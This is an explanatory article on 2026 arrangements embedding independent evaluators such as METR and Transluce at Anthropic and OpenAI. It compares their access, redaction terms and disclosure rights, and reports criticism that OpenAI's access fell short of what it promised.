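On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the evidence would help attackers or competitors, so it shows the evidence to evaluators who publish their conclusions. Anthropic expects evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Its other evaluators include SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, so both groups behind the 2023 tests are still involved.

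Anthropic supplies six METR employees with equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the employees' reports but can require redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose this and to list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but still have to trust METR's judgement of it.

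OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), the company had published principles for such work in September, including time to fix problems before publication. The terms vary by assessor. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months at OpenAI for a team of six, with the right to explain publicly how the conditions limited its work. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, agreed to a six-week pilot, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail.

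| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like" | A handful of models, including at least one used only inside the company, and selected internal tests |
| Who writes the report | METR | Transluce |
| Redactions | Anthropic may redact non-public information | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information |
| Other limits on results | None stated | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
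| Disclosing the limits | METR may disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Transluce may say if restrictions affected its conclusions |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asks for and what OpenAI refuses. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

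The assessors' limited access became the main complaint, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to staff it had not approved in advance, that no standards for this kind of work existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and was glad that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but agreed that the arrangement fell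 short of Altman's promise.

The ban on publishing results about internal models seems the more serious restriction. Barnes argued in 2023, and Apollo in 2026, that a model can be dangerous before it is released to the public. Under Transluce's agreement, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report, but the public sees only the results for models that OpenAI has already released.
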